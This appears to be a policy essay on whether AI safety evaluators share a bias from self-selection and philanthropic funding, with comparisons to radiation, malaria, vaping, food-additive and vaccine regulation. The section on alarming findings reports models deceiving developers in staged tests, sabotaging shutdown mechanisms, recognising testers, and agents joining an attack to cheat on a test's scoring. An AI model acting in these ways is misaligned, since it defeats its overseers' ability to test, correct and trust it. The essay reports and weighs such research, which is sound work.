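Worried people can be overrepresented in a group without anyone intending it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event, before the speakers began, for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the figure researchers gave in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The main reason for the gap was probably that the attendees had chosen to come, though the wording of the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023. A career in AI safety takes far more commitment than attending an event, so this selection may be stronger among the experts.

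But some people do change their minds. Nadav Brandes, the geneticist whom AFP interviewed for Khaleej Times, was sceptical when AI became a major cause for effective altruists, and found it "a little bit off-putting". He now says he was "totally wrong". A critic could say that the people around him persuaded him, while Brandes would presumably credit the arguments. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to question newcomers before their first course and again some years later, including those who had left.

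If worried people choose the field, a regulator that hired evaluators from banks or the nuclear industry would have a less worried staff. If the work itself makes people worried, those recruits would soon come to agree with their colleagues, and it would be harder to dismiss that agreement as a product of who had applied.

### What the worried disagree about

Critics are right that some of the people who have designed or overseen official tests think the danger is enormous. Geoffrey Irving, whom Britain's AI Security Institute listed as a research director in early 2025, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. Paul Christiano, formerly head of AI safety at the American institute, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

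Irving's estimate comes from a series of Palisade Research interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. The interviewees draw different conclusions from their fears. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high, and stays at the company because he thinks his work reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Irving thinks that the companies exaggerate their need to coordinate and that any of them could stop on its own.

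They also disagree about dates, and some are very unsure of their own forecasts. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting superintelligence soon, gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of not arriving until after 2195. At the February meeting, participants leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger that AI takes over, and strongly towards spending more on the danger that people use AI to seize power. The wider profession is also divided about pace. In the 2024 survey, 34% of AI researchers wanted faster progress over the next five years, 34% wanted slower progress and 29% wanted no change.

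These disagreements make a single party line unlikely, but panel members who disagree about pauses, treaties and dates could still agree to refuse a particular model.

### From a fear to a verdict

Someone may think AI has a 25% chance of ending in disaster this century and still believe that this year's chatbot is almost certainly harmless. Critics who quote an evaluator's general forecast usually overlook this difference between the risk from AI over the century and the risk from one model.

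An evaluator's prior belief about the model itself does affect the verdict. Suppose that before testing, one evaluator thinks a particular model has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 0.4%. The model then passes a test that every safe model would pass and a dangerous model would pass only once in a thousand times. The first evaluator's estimate falls to about 1 in 3,000 and the second's to about 1 in 250,000. If the acceptable-risk threshold is 1 in 80,000, the first evaluator would reject the model and the second would approve it on the same evidence, though neither has reasoned badly.

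If the model then passes a second, equally good test, the first evaluator's estimate falls to about 1 in 3 million and she approves it too. Strong evidence can therefore outweigh a pessimistic initial estimate. But the calculation assumes that the two tests are independent, so that a model that wrongly passed one would be no more likely to wrongly pass the other. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the research group Transluce found that models respond differently depending on who they believe is talking to them and are more cautious with people from AI laboratories, though the effects were small on average. A model that could recognise testers might pass every test they set, and an evaluator who suspected this could reasonably keep refusing to approve it.

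Effective altruists may be readier than most people to act on such a suspicion. The Economist's editorial in the Hindustan Times argues that when reasoning leads to an intolerable conclusion, one of its steps must be faulty, and that the movement's members instead enjoy conclusions that look perverse. An evaluator with that habit might trust a clever argument for danger over many clean test results. The Economist also worries that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI. But the editorial points out that they helped start OpenAI and Anthropic, and so have probably accelerated AI.

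### Findings that disappointed the alarmed

METR's 2025 trial produced the best-known result that went against what a group worried about AI might have wanted to find. A large gain for programmers would have supported METR's concern that AI could speed up its own development. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected the tools to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with AI, and afterwards still believed it had saved them time.

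METR repeated the exercise with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the result had probably changed. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less. METR warned that these figures were unreliable because some developers refused to work without AI and others held back the tasks on which it would help most. This made the benefit look smaller than it was, so the warning did favour METR's concerns. But METR presented this as a problem with its experiment, when a group intent on frightening people could have announced a dramatic reversal.

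In June 2026 METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This is only modest evidence against the idea that METR's staff condemn everything they evaluate, because full automation is such a demanding standard that even someone very alarmed about AI could have agreed with the verdict.

The biology results are more informative. In 2025 SecureBio and its collaborators reported that an OpenAI model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work in their own specialities. This suggested that a novice with a chatbot might soon be able to do laboratory work that had once required years of training. The research group Active Site tested the idea that summer by giving 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the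 rest could use only the internet. The group reported in 2026 that 5.2% of those with AI had completed the main sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial shows that people who study catastrophic misuse will publish a result that makes it look less imminent. Today's models could still be harmful, since the AI users did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks and the models tested are now more than a year old.

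A complaint very close to the critics' own has come from inside Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the bodies they accuse. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Chris Summerfield, one of the institute's research directors, and his colleagues compared studies of "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They thought both fields had relied too much on anecdotes and had been too quick to see human motives in what they observed. They also warned of a risk of groupthink, because a small, close-knit set of authors who expect superintelligence soon had written most of the scheming papers.

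### Alarming findings and what became of them

Other groups have partly confirmed the research that Summerfield criticised. Apollo Research reported in December 2024 that several leading models would deceive their developers in staged tests when that helped them pursue a goal. In September 2025 OpenAI published joint work with Apollo showing that its o3 model acted covertly in 13% of test cases and that further training cut this to 0.4%. OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault in its own product. But the tests were artificial, and the researchers warned that models could often tell they were being tested.

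In 2025 Palisade reported that some models had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down so that they could finish a task. Nanda and a colleague at Google DeepMind examined a similar case and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made the priority clear, the behaviour disappeared. Palisade later reported that several models still interfered with shutdown when told explicitly not to, so the dispute isn't over. Nanda, who thinks the chance of extinction is at least 10%, still looked for an innocent explanation of a frightening result and published it.

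The most serious alarm concerned the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The investigators aren't the only source for the break-in, because OpenAI had disclosed it in July, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. The agents' motives are harder for outsiders to check. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat on it. This is a less frightening explanation than an attempt to break free, which the investigators could have alleged if they had wanted to cause the most alarm.

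The AI Security Institute's reports on safeguards are also mixed. In December 2025 it said it had found ways around the protections of every system it had tested. It also said that, in one area of biological misuse, this took experts 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Developers can use the report to fix the weaknesses and to show their progress.

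The Economist credits the movement with repeatedly predicting AI's rapid progress, and says that many recent incidents resemble scenarios described on effective altruist blogs years ago. This is a fair point in Goldman's terms, since a track record is one of the few things a novice can check. It supports the movement's judgement about what AI will be able to do, but is weaker support for its forecasts of extinction, which no incident so far has tested.

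These examples are not a random sample. A fair count would include every report the evaluators have written, including any the companies kept private, and compare each with what happened later. But a group that always warned of danger would not have produced the record described here.

### What would confirm the premise

All of these verdicts were given in reports, and no evaluator with ties to the donors has yet had the power to refuse a release. Having that power can change how an evaluator judges the same evidence. Today, when an evaluator reports no sign of danger, the developer goes ahead with the release. If developers had to show affirmatively that a system was safe, that finding might not be enough.

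In the biology trial, AI made a novice an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Someone looking for proof of harm would find none, because the range includes no effect. An official who needed proof of safety could point out that the range also includes more than a doubling of the novice's chances. Both would be reading the trial correctly, so the experts' record of honestly reporting reassuring results can't show how they would vote on a licence.

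A single refusal to approve a model would be weak evidence that the experts' beliefs had shaped their verdict. The Economist notes that in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped plans to release its latest model after it appeared too dangerous in testing, and nobody thinks OpenAI did so to stop AI. It would also be weak evidence if a refused model later proved harmless in another country, since a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster usually won't cause one.

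A consistent difference between specialists with and without ties to effective altruism would be more convincing. Suppose both groups received the same test results and the same acceptable-risk threshold, with the developer's name removed. If those with ties refused approval far more often, and their written risk estimates did not explain the difference, they would probably be enforcing a preference that was not part of the threshold. It would also count heavily against evaluators if they wrote down in advance what evidence would satisfy them, received it, and then asked for something else.

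## Donor-funded and self-selected experts in other regulated fields

Outside AI, small groups of experts funded by a foundation, a campaign or an industry have shaped binding standards, and critics have accused them of ideology or self-interest. Some of these disputes are old enough that readers can see what became of the standards.

### The geneticists behind the radiation rules

In 1954 the Rockefeller Foundation decided to pay for a study of atomic radiation and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to organise it. *A message to Fukushima* puts the foundation's grants to the academy at $275,000. The academy's president, Detlev Bronk, was also a Rockefeller trustee, and Warren Weaver, an officer of the foundation, chaired the panel on genetics. According to *The 10th anniversary of the publication of genes and environment*, a memoir hostile to the panel, 13 of its 17 members were geneticists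 and most members believed that every dose of radiation did harm. The panel's best-known member was Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for discovering that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies.

The panel reported in June 1956 and recommended what scientists now call the linear no-threshold model, in which risk rises in proportion to dose. Under this model, if a large dose harms one person in a hundred, a tenth of that dose harms one in a thousand, and only a dose of zero is harmless. The older view was that radiation is harmless below some threshold. The panel was concerned with inherited mutations, but regulators later also applied the model to cancer, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1991 exposure rules on it.

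The American toxicologist Edward Calabrese has attacked this history in a long series of articles since 2009. *On the origins of the linear no-threshold (LNT) dogma* calls the actions behind the model "ideologically driven and deliberately and deceptively misleading". Calabrese (2017), in *LNTgate*, accuses the panel of falsifying and fabricating the research record. Adams (2014), in *Motives for pushing a no-threshold dose radiation risk model (LNT) in 1955-56*, also relays a claim that private letters show some members exaggerating the danger to promote their own science. The case has almost every feature that critics see in AI safety: one rich foundation, a chairman who worked for it, members who shared a belief, and a strict standard as the result.

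The physicist Jan Beyea reviewed the same records and disagreed. In *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science*, he found that the evidence available at the time overwhelmingly favoured a linear model for genetic damage, and that nobody had suppressed any calculations. The studies that did not fit a linear model more often suggested that low doses were more harmful than the model predicted. He thinks Calabrese paid too little attention to statistics and misread some of the texts he quotes.

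*Of Epistemes and Insects* cites the geneticist James Crow's recollection that the panel's main dispute was over how to turn mutations into an estimate of harm. Muller wanted to count the total loss of Darwinian fitness far into the future. Many of his colleagues thought it misleading to equate human welfare with fitness, and the report contained a compromise that both sides could sign. Longtermists and their critics have a similar argument about future people. The geneticists agreed that no dose was safe despite their dispute.

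*Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri* defends one of Muller's students, whose experiments had suggested by 1939 that there was no safe dose, and notes that the leading geneticists Calabrese accused were all dead when he wrote. The US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have helped fund Calabrese's own research, and an oil company has an interest in how regulators treat small doses of carcinogens. Neither his funding nor the panel's Rockefeller money shows that their conclusions were wrong.

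The model no longer depends on what happened in 1956. Beyea (2016), in *The linear no-threshold theory*, notes that fruit-fly data stopped being important in the 1960s, when results from mice became available. The model now rests on cancer records from 125,000 atomic-bomb survivors, 17,000 people exposed along the Techa River in Russia, and between 300,000 and 600,000 radiation workers. Even if the panel had been dishonest, anyone who wanted to overturn today's model would have to account for those records.

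The records are much less helpful at low doses. Suppose a small dose gives cancer to one extra person in a thousand. About 400 in every thousand Americans get cancer at some point anyway, so a study would need to follow roughly 3.8 million exposed people, and as many unexposed, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Experts can therefore disagree about the same studies. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) reports that researchers at Idaho National Laboratory found no consistent sign of harm from doses below 10 rem received slowly (the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year). The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, takes a similar view. But when studies are too small to detect an effect, their failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

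### What happened when a president ordered a rethink

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model. The American Institute of Physics reports that in the order he criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". He also objected to a rule that follows from the model, that companies must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This rule closely resembles the British principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

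The NRC had already considered the scientific argument. In 2015 it received three petitions asking it to abandon the model on the ground that low doses of radiation are good for people. The petitioners wanted to double the limit for workers, raise the public's limit to match, and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021 because no authoritative scientific body supported basing regulation on that health claim.

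This time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the linear model even though the president wanted to quadruple nuclear power by 2050. Its *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, published in July 2026, concludes that no alternative has enough scientific support to be used in regulation. It cites a 2020 analysis suggesting that if there is a threshold, it is no higher than 1 rem, well below the 5 rem that a worker may receive in a year. This was a hard test for the standard, because its reviewers had strong political reasons to find it wrong.

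After the review, the NRC proposed removing ALARA and relying on the existing dose limits, with extra precautions as a dose approaches them. It says companies often reduced very low doses "without a reasonable stopping point", partly because they feared enforcement. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule that drivers must go as slowly as they reasonably can. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, also thinks the rule is ambiguous, since people disagree about what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, objects that without ALARA companies will lose the incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public. The change could take effect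 early in 2027, and the Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it regulates.

Critics of an affirmative safety requirement for AI have a useful precedent in ALARA, the principle that radiation doses should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable." The official dose limits stayed the same for decades, but companies were expected to do more to reduce doses below those limits, without a vote or new evidence of danger. An AI standard that required "sufficient" evidence could become stricter in the same way.

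The drift was expensive in places, but by the NRC's own figures it came nowhere near a ban. The agency expects the full package of changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of that went to the 90 or so reactors now running, each would save only roughly $100,000 a year. The estimate may miss the cost of reactors that nobody built because of the rules, which is what supporters of the change worry about most.

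Regulators didn't always adopt the limits that experts recommended, either. Around 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose advice most countries follow, cut its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2. The NRC kept its limit at 5. In 2012 its staff asked to begin work on a lower limit, and the commissioners, whom the president appoints, refused again.

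### Malaria research and the Gates Foundation

The Gates Foundation's money transformed malaria research. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) reports that the foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on it since 2000, while spending in the 1990s had averaged $84 million a year. The Scientist's *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health* reports that only three experts made the key recommendations on about $550 million a year for global health in the foundation's early days. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine received a $40 million malaria grant, which a director of the project said was twenty times the size of what the school normally called a large grant.

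Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), thought Gates Foundation money was making scientists less independent. In a memo to his director-general in late 2007, he wrote that leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their research funding depended on one another's. The New York Times obtained the memo after it had reached the heads of several other health agencies, and reported on it in *Gates Foundation’s Influence Criticized* in February 2008. Kochi said that each scientist had a "vested interest to safeguard the work of the others", which made it hard to find anyone to review a proposal independently. He also worried that the foundation was determined to have its favoured research guide WHO's recommendations.

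This is the Funding premise almost word for word, except that Kochi was describing experts too optimistic about their own remedies. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that it did not "hold captive" the scientists it supported. "We encourage a lot of external review," he said. Women's Bioethics Blog's *Science* (2008) noted that WHO quickly made it known that Kochi was not speaking for the organisation.

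Yamada's answer does not fully address the complaint. If a foundation has funded most of the people qualified to write outside reviews, asking for more reviews will not make the reviewers independent of it. AI safety has this problem too, especially where the same advisers help several donors choose grants.

Kochi also disagreed with the foundation about strategy. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008) reports that hardly any experts expected this within a few decades. Kochi, who wanted to spend more on measures such as mosquito nets, accused the foundation of pressing scientists to follow its approach. The eradication goal changed what researchers worked on. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting* describes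 a new emphasis on vaccines that stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease, even though recipients could still fall ill.

A donor who chooses a field's research topics has considerable influence over it, but that doesn't make the field's results wrong. For example, WHO and Gates-funded scientists disagreed over a plan to give infants preventive doses of an old malaria drug. A pooled analysis of six placebo-controlled trials, published in *The Lancet* in 2009, found about 30% fewer malaria cases among infants who received the drug, and WHO recommended the treatment for parts of Africa the next year. Gates money had supported much of this research, but the donor's enthusiasm could not affect which infants fell ill, and sceptics who distrusted the researchers could examine the trials.

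Being able to count cases also helped outsiders with no laboratory catch both the foundation and Kochi, its leading critic, using the same weak evidence. In February 2008 Kochi told The New York Times that child deaths from malaria had fallen by 50–60% in Zambia, Ethiopia and Rwanda. GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) passes on a complaint from Aid Watch, a blog critical of foreign aid, that he had rushed a dubious report to the press and that the Gateses were still repeating discredited numbers.

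### Anti-tobacco money and vaping rules in the Philippines

In 2016 the Philippine Food and Drug Administration applied for a $150,430 grant from the International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease. The money came from Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of the American businessman Michael Bloomberg. Journal News' *FDA urged to reject foreign money influencing local policy* (2021) reports that it paid mainly for temporary staff to draft the agency's tobacco policies. The agency's head, Rolando Domingo, admitted what the grant was for. The grant was about a nineteenth of what Open Philanthropy paid for its 2022 technology fellows in Washington, but it was much more directly connected to the rules.

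The funding became known in October 2020, at a public consultation on draft rules for heated tobacco products. Estrellita Suansing, a member of Congress, asked whether the agency had taken money from abroad. *FDA admits hiring people to draft regulations on vapes using anti-tobacco money* reports that one official refused to answer before a more senior one confirmed that it had. Suansing and a colleague moved to suspend the consultations, and a House committee opened an inquiry in 2021.

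At a hearing that June, lawmakers questioned officials for more than three hours. Manila Bulletin's *FDA hit for getting funds from anti-smoking advocates* (2021) reports that the lawmakers accused the agency of taking money "in exchange for" policies the donors had decided in advance. One called the grant an attack on the country's independence. Another, Rufus Rodriguez, asked, "Why are you waging a war against a legitimate industry?" Domingo said his staff had been fair and had listened to everyone, including the tobacco companies.

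The lawmakers had a strong case about disclosure. People at a consultation should know who is paying the drafters, and an agency that hesitates to tell them looks as if it has something to hide. Americans for Tax Reform, which opposes such regulation, says the inquiry's report recommended requiring the agency and the health department to disclose all foreign donations, with detailed receipts.

The charge that the donors had bought the policy is weaker. In May 2020 The Union had called on poorer countries to ban the sale of e-cigarettes altogether, but the Philippine agency was drafting rules for selling them. It had little choice, because Congress had passed a law that January allowing sales to people aged 21 or over. The drafters may have been stricter on the details than others would have been, but they did not decide whether e-cigarettes could be sold.

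The accusers had interests too. Vera Files, a Philippine investigative news site, notes that the lawmaker who initiated the hearing, Deogracias Victor Savellano, represented a province whose Candon City is known as the country's tobacco capital. Congress later passed a vaping law, which took effect in 2022, gave the trade department the main role in regulating vapes and lowered the minimum age to 18. The presidents of 43 medical groups objected to the bill, and the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism quotes a children's rights campaigner who blamed tobacco lobbying. Whether or not he was right, the complaint about outside money ended with the agency's experts losing power to a department whose main concern is business.

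American critics of effective altruism who have investments in AI or take donations from AI companies are in a similar position to the Philippine lawmakers. They can still be right about who funds whom, but the alternative to a donor-funded expert may be an expert the industry has chosen.

### Food additives and the manufacturer's own experts

American food law shows how that alternative works. Since 1958 it has had an affirmative safety requirement, under which manufacturers must show that a new food additive is safe before they sell it. The law exempts substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) by qualified experts, which suited familiar ingredients such as vinegar. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later let manufacturers decide whether a new ingredient qualified, without having to tell the agency.

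*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined who made 451 safety decisions about food additives that companies voluntarily reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22% of the decisions, and an employee of a consulting firm selected by the manufacturer made another 13%. Expert panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultants made the remaining 64%. These panels often drew on the same people. Ten individuals each served on at least 27 panels, and 225 of the 290 panels included at least one of them.

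In NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, a defender of the system said the researchers should be pleased to see an eminent toxicologist on so many panels. AI evaluators likewise reply that the best-qualified people are bound to turn up repeatedly. This argument has some force in both fields. But companies that keep hiring a toxicologist have also found him satisfactory, and nobody can tell from his credentials whether that or his expertise explains why he is hired so often.

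The study counted ties but did not test whether any additive was dangerous, so it can't show that the panels reached wrong conclusions. It also leaves out decisions that companies never reported, which are probably worse. Several of its researchers had an interest in the outcome, since they worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which was campaigning for stricter rules on additives and now helps to fund METR.

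Marion Nestle, a nutrition professor at New York University, praised the study in a commentary that the Food Packaging Forum summarises. She noted that people focus on financial ties because other conflicts of interest are harder to monitor. A regulator can ask a toxicologist for his client list, but it's much harder to find out how strongly he feels about sweeteners. The AI evaluators' own standard has the same gap in its coverage of non-financial conflicts.

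Thomas Neltner suggested that experts whose conflicts of interest would disqualify them from an FDA advisory committee shouldn't serve on a company's panel either. His group also wanted companies to report every decision, with the financial interests of whoever made it. The FDA replied in 2013 that it encouraged companies to report.

Further action took another thirteen years. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, told the FDA in March 2025 to look for a way to end the secret decisions, and in August 2026 the agency proposed to make reporting compulsory. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) counts seven exceptions. Under the proposal, companies could still sell a substance while the FDA was reviewing it, and they would not at first have to submit safety data for substances already on the market. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No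 More?* (2026) expects a serious legal challenge to the FDA's authority.

The requirement was strict as written but became lenient in practice, because companies found an exemption and chose the experts who applied it. Companies have kept introducing new food ingredients for almost seventy years, which doesn't fit well with the critics' prediction that an affirmative requirement must turn into a ban. But food companies had the exemption, and an AI law might not include one.

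### How AI compares

| | Radiation | Malaria | Vaping in the Philippines | Food additives | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert pool | 17 on the 1956 panel; large today | Large, with a few advisers guiding the main donor | A few drafters; many researchers abroad | Ten people shared most of the panels | A few dozen organisations that test models |
| Who pays | One foundation at first, later mostly governments | One dominant foundation, plus governments | A public agency with a small outside grant | The manufacturer | One dominant donor, plus companies and governments |
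| Outcome data | Good at high doses, poor at low ones | Good, from trials and counts of cases | Good for smoking, short-term for vaping | Mostly from animals | Growing for misuse, none for extinction |
| Who signs | Commissioners whom the president appoints | WHO, then each government | The agency, under laws Congress can change | The manufacturer | The developer |
| Rival experts | Yes, with their own institutions | Some, including WHO's own staff | Yes, mainly abroad | Yes, outside the industry | Few with access to the newest models |

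Regulated fields normally begin with a small group of people who worry about the danger. Few scientists in 1954 had studied what radiation does to genes, and those who had mostly thought it mattered. Radiation protection then grew because hospitals, power plants and governments needed specialists and paid to train them. AI evaluation is at an earlier stage. But a field's pool of experts doesn't always grow. The food panels relied on the same ten people for years because the manufacturers who hired them had no reason to look for anyone else.

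Other regulated fields have also had concentrated funding. Coefficient Giving provided 72% of AI safety philanthropy in 2025, but the Rockefeller Foundation alone paid for the genetics panel, and the Gates Foundation's arrival changed malaria research at least as much as Coefficient Giving has changed AI safety. Public money eventually made radiation scientists less dependent on Rockefeller. Britain has started to provide public money for AI, on a much larger scale than the United States.

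The critics have a stronger point about outcome data. The geneticists of 1956 made a guess, but the lifetime outcomes of hundreds of thousands of exposed people could have proved it badly wrong. The malaria trials could record which infants got malaria. Nobody will ever have such records for human extinction, so an AI threshold could stay too strict indefinitely without anyone being able to show that it was. Even with excellent records at high doses, people have argued about the effects of low doses for seventy years.

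The lack of data affects some thresholds more than others. AI-assisted fraud and hacking cause losses that can be counted, so a regulator could loosen the relevant limit if the expected damage failed to appear. The difficulty is greatest with loss of control, the danger that many AI safety researchers care about most. Sceptics lack data there too. An economist or a nuclear engineer who set the threshold instead would also have to guess, and her guess might be different, but there is no evidence in the record that it would be better.

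The other fields offer critics less support on the question of who signs the rules. In none of the four cases could the donor-funded experts put a rule into force alone. The NRC's commissioners twice declined to lower the limit for workers, WHO could ignore the scientists or their critics, and the Philippine Congress moved the subject to another department. Under most proposals for AI, a minister or agency head would also sign the standards.

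A signature matters less, however, when only one group can write the text. Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model, and the agency kept it because nobody had a better one ready. That is how regulation should work if the scientific consensus was right, but the president would see the same result if a committed group had produced the consensus. He could at least turn to Idaho National Laboratory and the Health Physics Society, whose members have long worked in the subject and owe nothing to the geneticists.

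A president who distrusted METR's account of a new model would have fewer other experts to consult. Many academics are sceptical about AI risk, and researchers in AI ethics have their own reasons to dispute the community's priorities. Most of them have never tested an unreleased model, because the companies decide who gets access. The companies' own safety teams know the models best, but they have a financial interest in a favourable result, and many of their members came through the same courses and forums as the evaluators. Accenture's arrival at Anthropic may begin a rival profession or produce something closer to the food panels.

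Rival experts can be useful even when they are mistaken. Calabrese's accusations led Beyea to check the record of 1956, and the petitions against the linear model obliged the NRC to explain publicly why it was keeping the model. Beyea concluded that scientists should answer such challenges early, because otherwise the challenges reach politicians before any expert has examined them.

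## Rules that stop one group from controlling a standard

According to the Safeguards premise, nothing in the process would correct for experts who share a conviction. American and European institutions already have several rules meant to stop one group from controlling a committee, but most grew out of worries about money. They work much better against members with a financial interest than against members who have a strong conviction and nothing to gain.

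### Balanced points of view

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs committees of outsiders that advise the US government. Agencies must keep the membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and must prevent inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who makes the appointments. This wording seems to cover beliefs as well as money. But the Act doesn't apply to state bodies, private evaluators or committees made up entirely of federal employees, so an agency that used its own staff to license AI models could ignore it.

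Judges have enforced the rule against groups whose members shared both an outlook and an occupation. In 2020 a federal court ruled against a presidential commission on policing because all its members came from law enforcement. AI safety researchers would be harder to challenge on this ground, since they work for universities, companies, charities and governments.

The most important recent test concerns the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members and began appointing new ones. The National Memo's *Judge Rejects RFK Jr's Unfit Vaccine Committee In Sweeping Decision*, an opinion piece hostile to Kennedy, quotes him calling the old committee "a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". In *My Perspective on the ACIP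 Lawsuit*, Siri, a lawyer who has long fought vaccine mandates, says the former members cared almost only about promoting vaccines and that the new ones brought some balance.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, making the same charge against the new committee and saying that most of its members shared Kennedy's anti-vaccine views. In January 2026 District Judge Brian Murphy let the case go ahead. Fierce Healthcare's *Judge allows providers' lawsuit against RFK Jr.'s ACIP changes to move forward* reports that he found it plausible that the committee was unfairly balanced towards sceptics of COVID-19 and mRNA vaccines.

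But when Murphy ruled against the government on 16 March, he based his decision on the members' lack of vaccine expertise, not on their opinions. His *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) finds that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency doctor, whom he accepted as experts in their own fields. He concluded that the medical groups would probably win, and did not decide whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence.

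Murphy wrote that a committee of non-experts can't represent balanced points of view "within the relevant scientific community". On this reading, balance means balance among qualified people. A court that applied this to an AI panel would first ask who had experience of assessing advanced models, and many of those people belong to the community that critics want to dilute. The court might see a panel of sceptical economists and nuclear engineers as non-experts, much like Kennedy's appointees.

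Retsef Levi, one of the members Murphy blocked, objects to this way of deciding who counts as an expert. He is a professor of operations management at MIT, and Murphy decided that his two papers on vaccines did not amount to expertise. In The Defender's *‘Unqualified’ Judge to Blame for ‘Highly Politicized’ Ruling*, Levi says that a judge isn't qualified to assess the members and that the pediatricians want to confine the debate to "very narrowly defined disciplines". The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to chair. Critics of AI safety could make the same complaint, and it has some merit, because a field that defines its own expertise can exclude its critics. It is less convincing as a defence of this committee, because the government gave the court only the short biographies on the committee's website, an effort that even Siri calls pathetic.

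Recruitment also helps explain why a qualified committee can be uniform. Under the old rules, finding new members took about two years. Officials sent the call for candidates to medical associations, academic centres, current and past members, and other contacts in vaccine research. This method finds experts, but it also favours people the existing experts know. An AI agency that advertised through the evaluators' own networks would have the same problem.

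### A committee that cannot meet

Murphy named nine members who lacked the necessary expertise, but he blocked 13. He left only the two newest, whose qualifications he had not examined. *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) records that the government wanted him to block only as many members as needed to correct any imbalance.

A US appeals court in Boston heard the government's appeal on 6 October. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the chief judge, David Barron, found no explanation in the order of why the law authorised blocking the appointees. He said it was hard to know "precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". The government did not appeal against the parts of the order that suspended the committee's earlier votes and a cut in the number of routine childhood vaccines, so those changes will remain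 blocked for now even if it wins.

The committee has not met since December 2025. On 30 October the CDC asked for new nominations. Jaxen, who sympathises with Kennedy, wrote in mid-November in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* that officials had cancelled three meetings, scheduled the next for February 2027, and were still waiting for the appeal court.

Because of the delay, patients are paying for vaccines themselves. Most private insurers don't have to cover a vaccine at no charge to patients until the committee recommends it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for a flu vaccine that regulators had approved in August 2026. If the recommendation came in January 2027, insurers might not have to cover the vaccine until January 2029.

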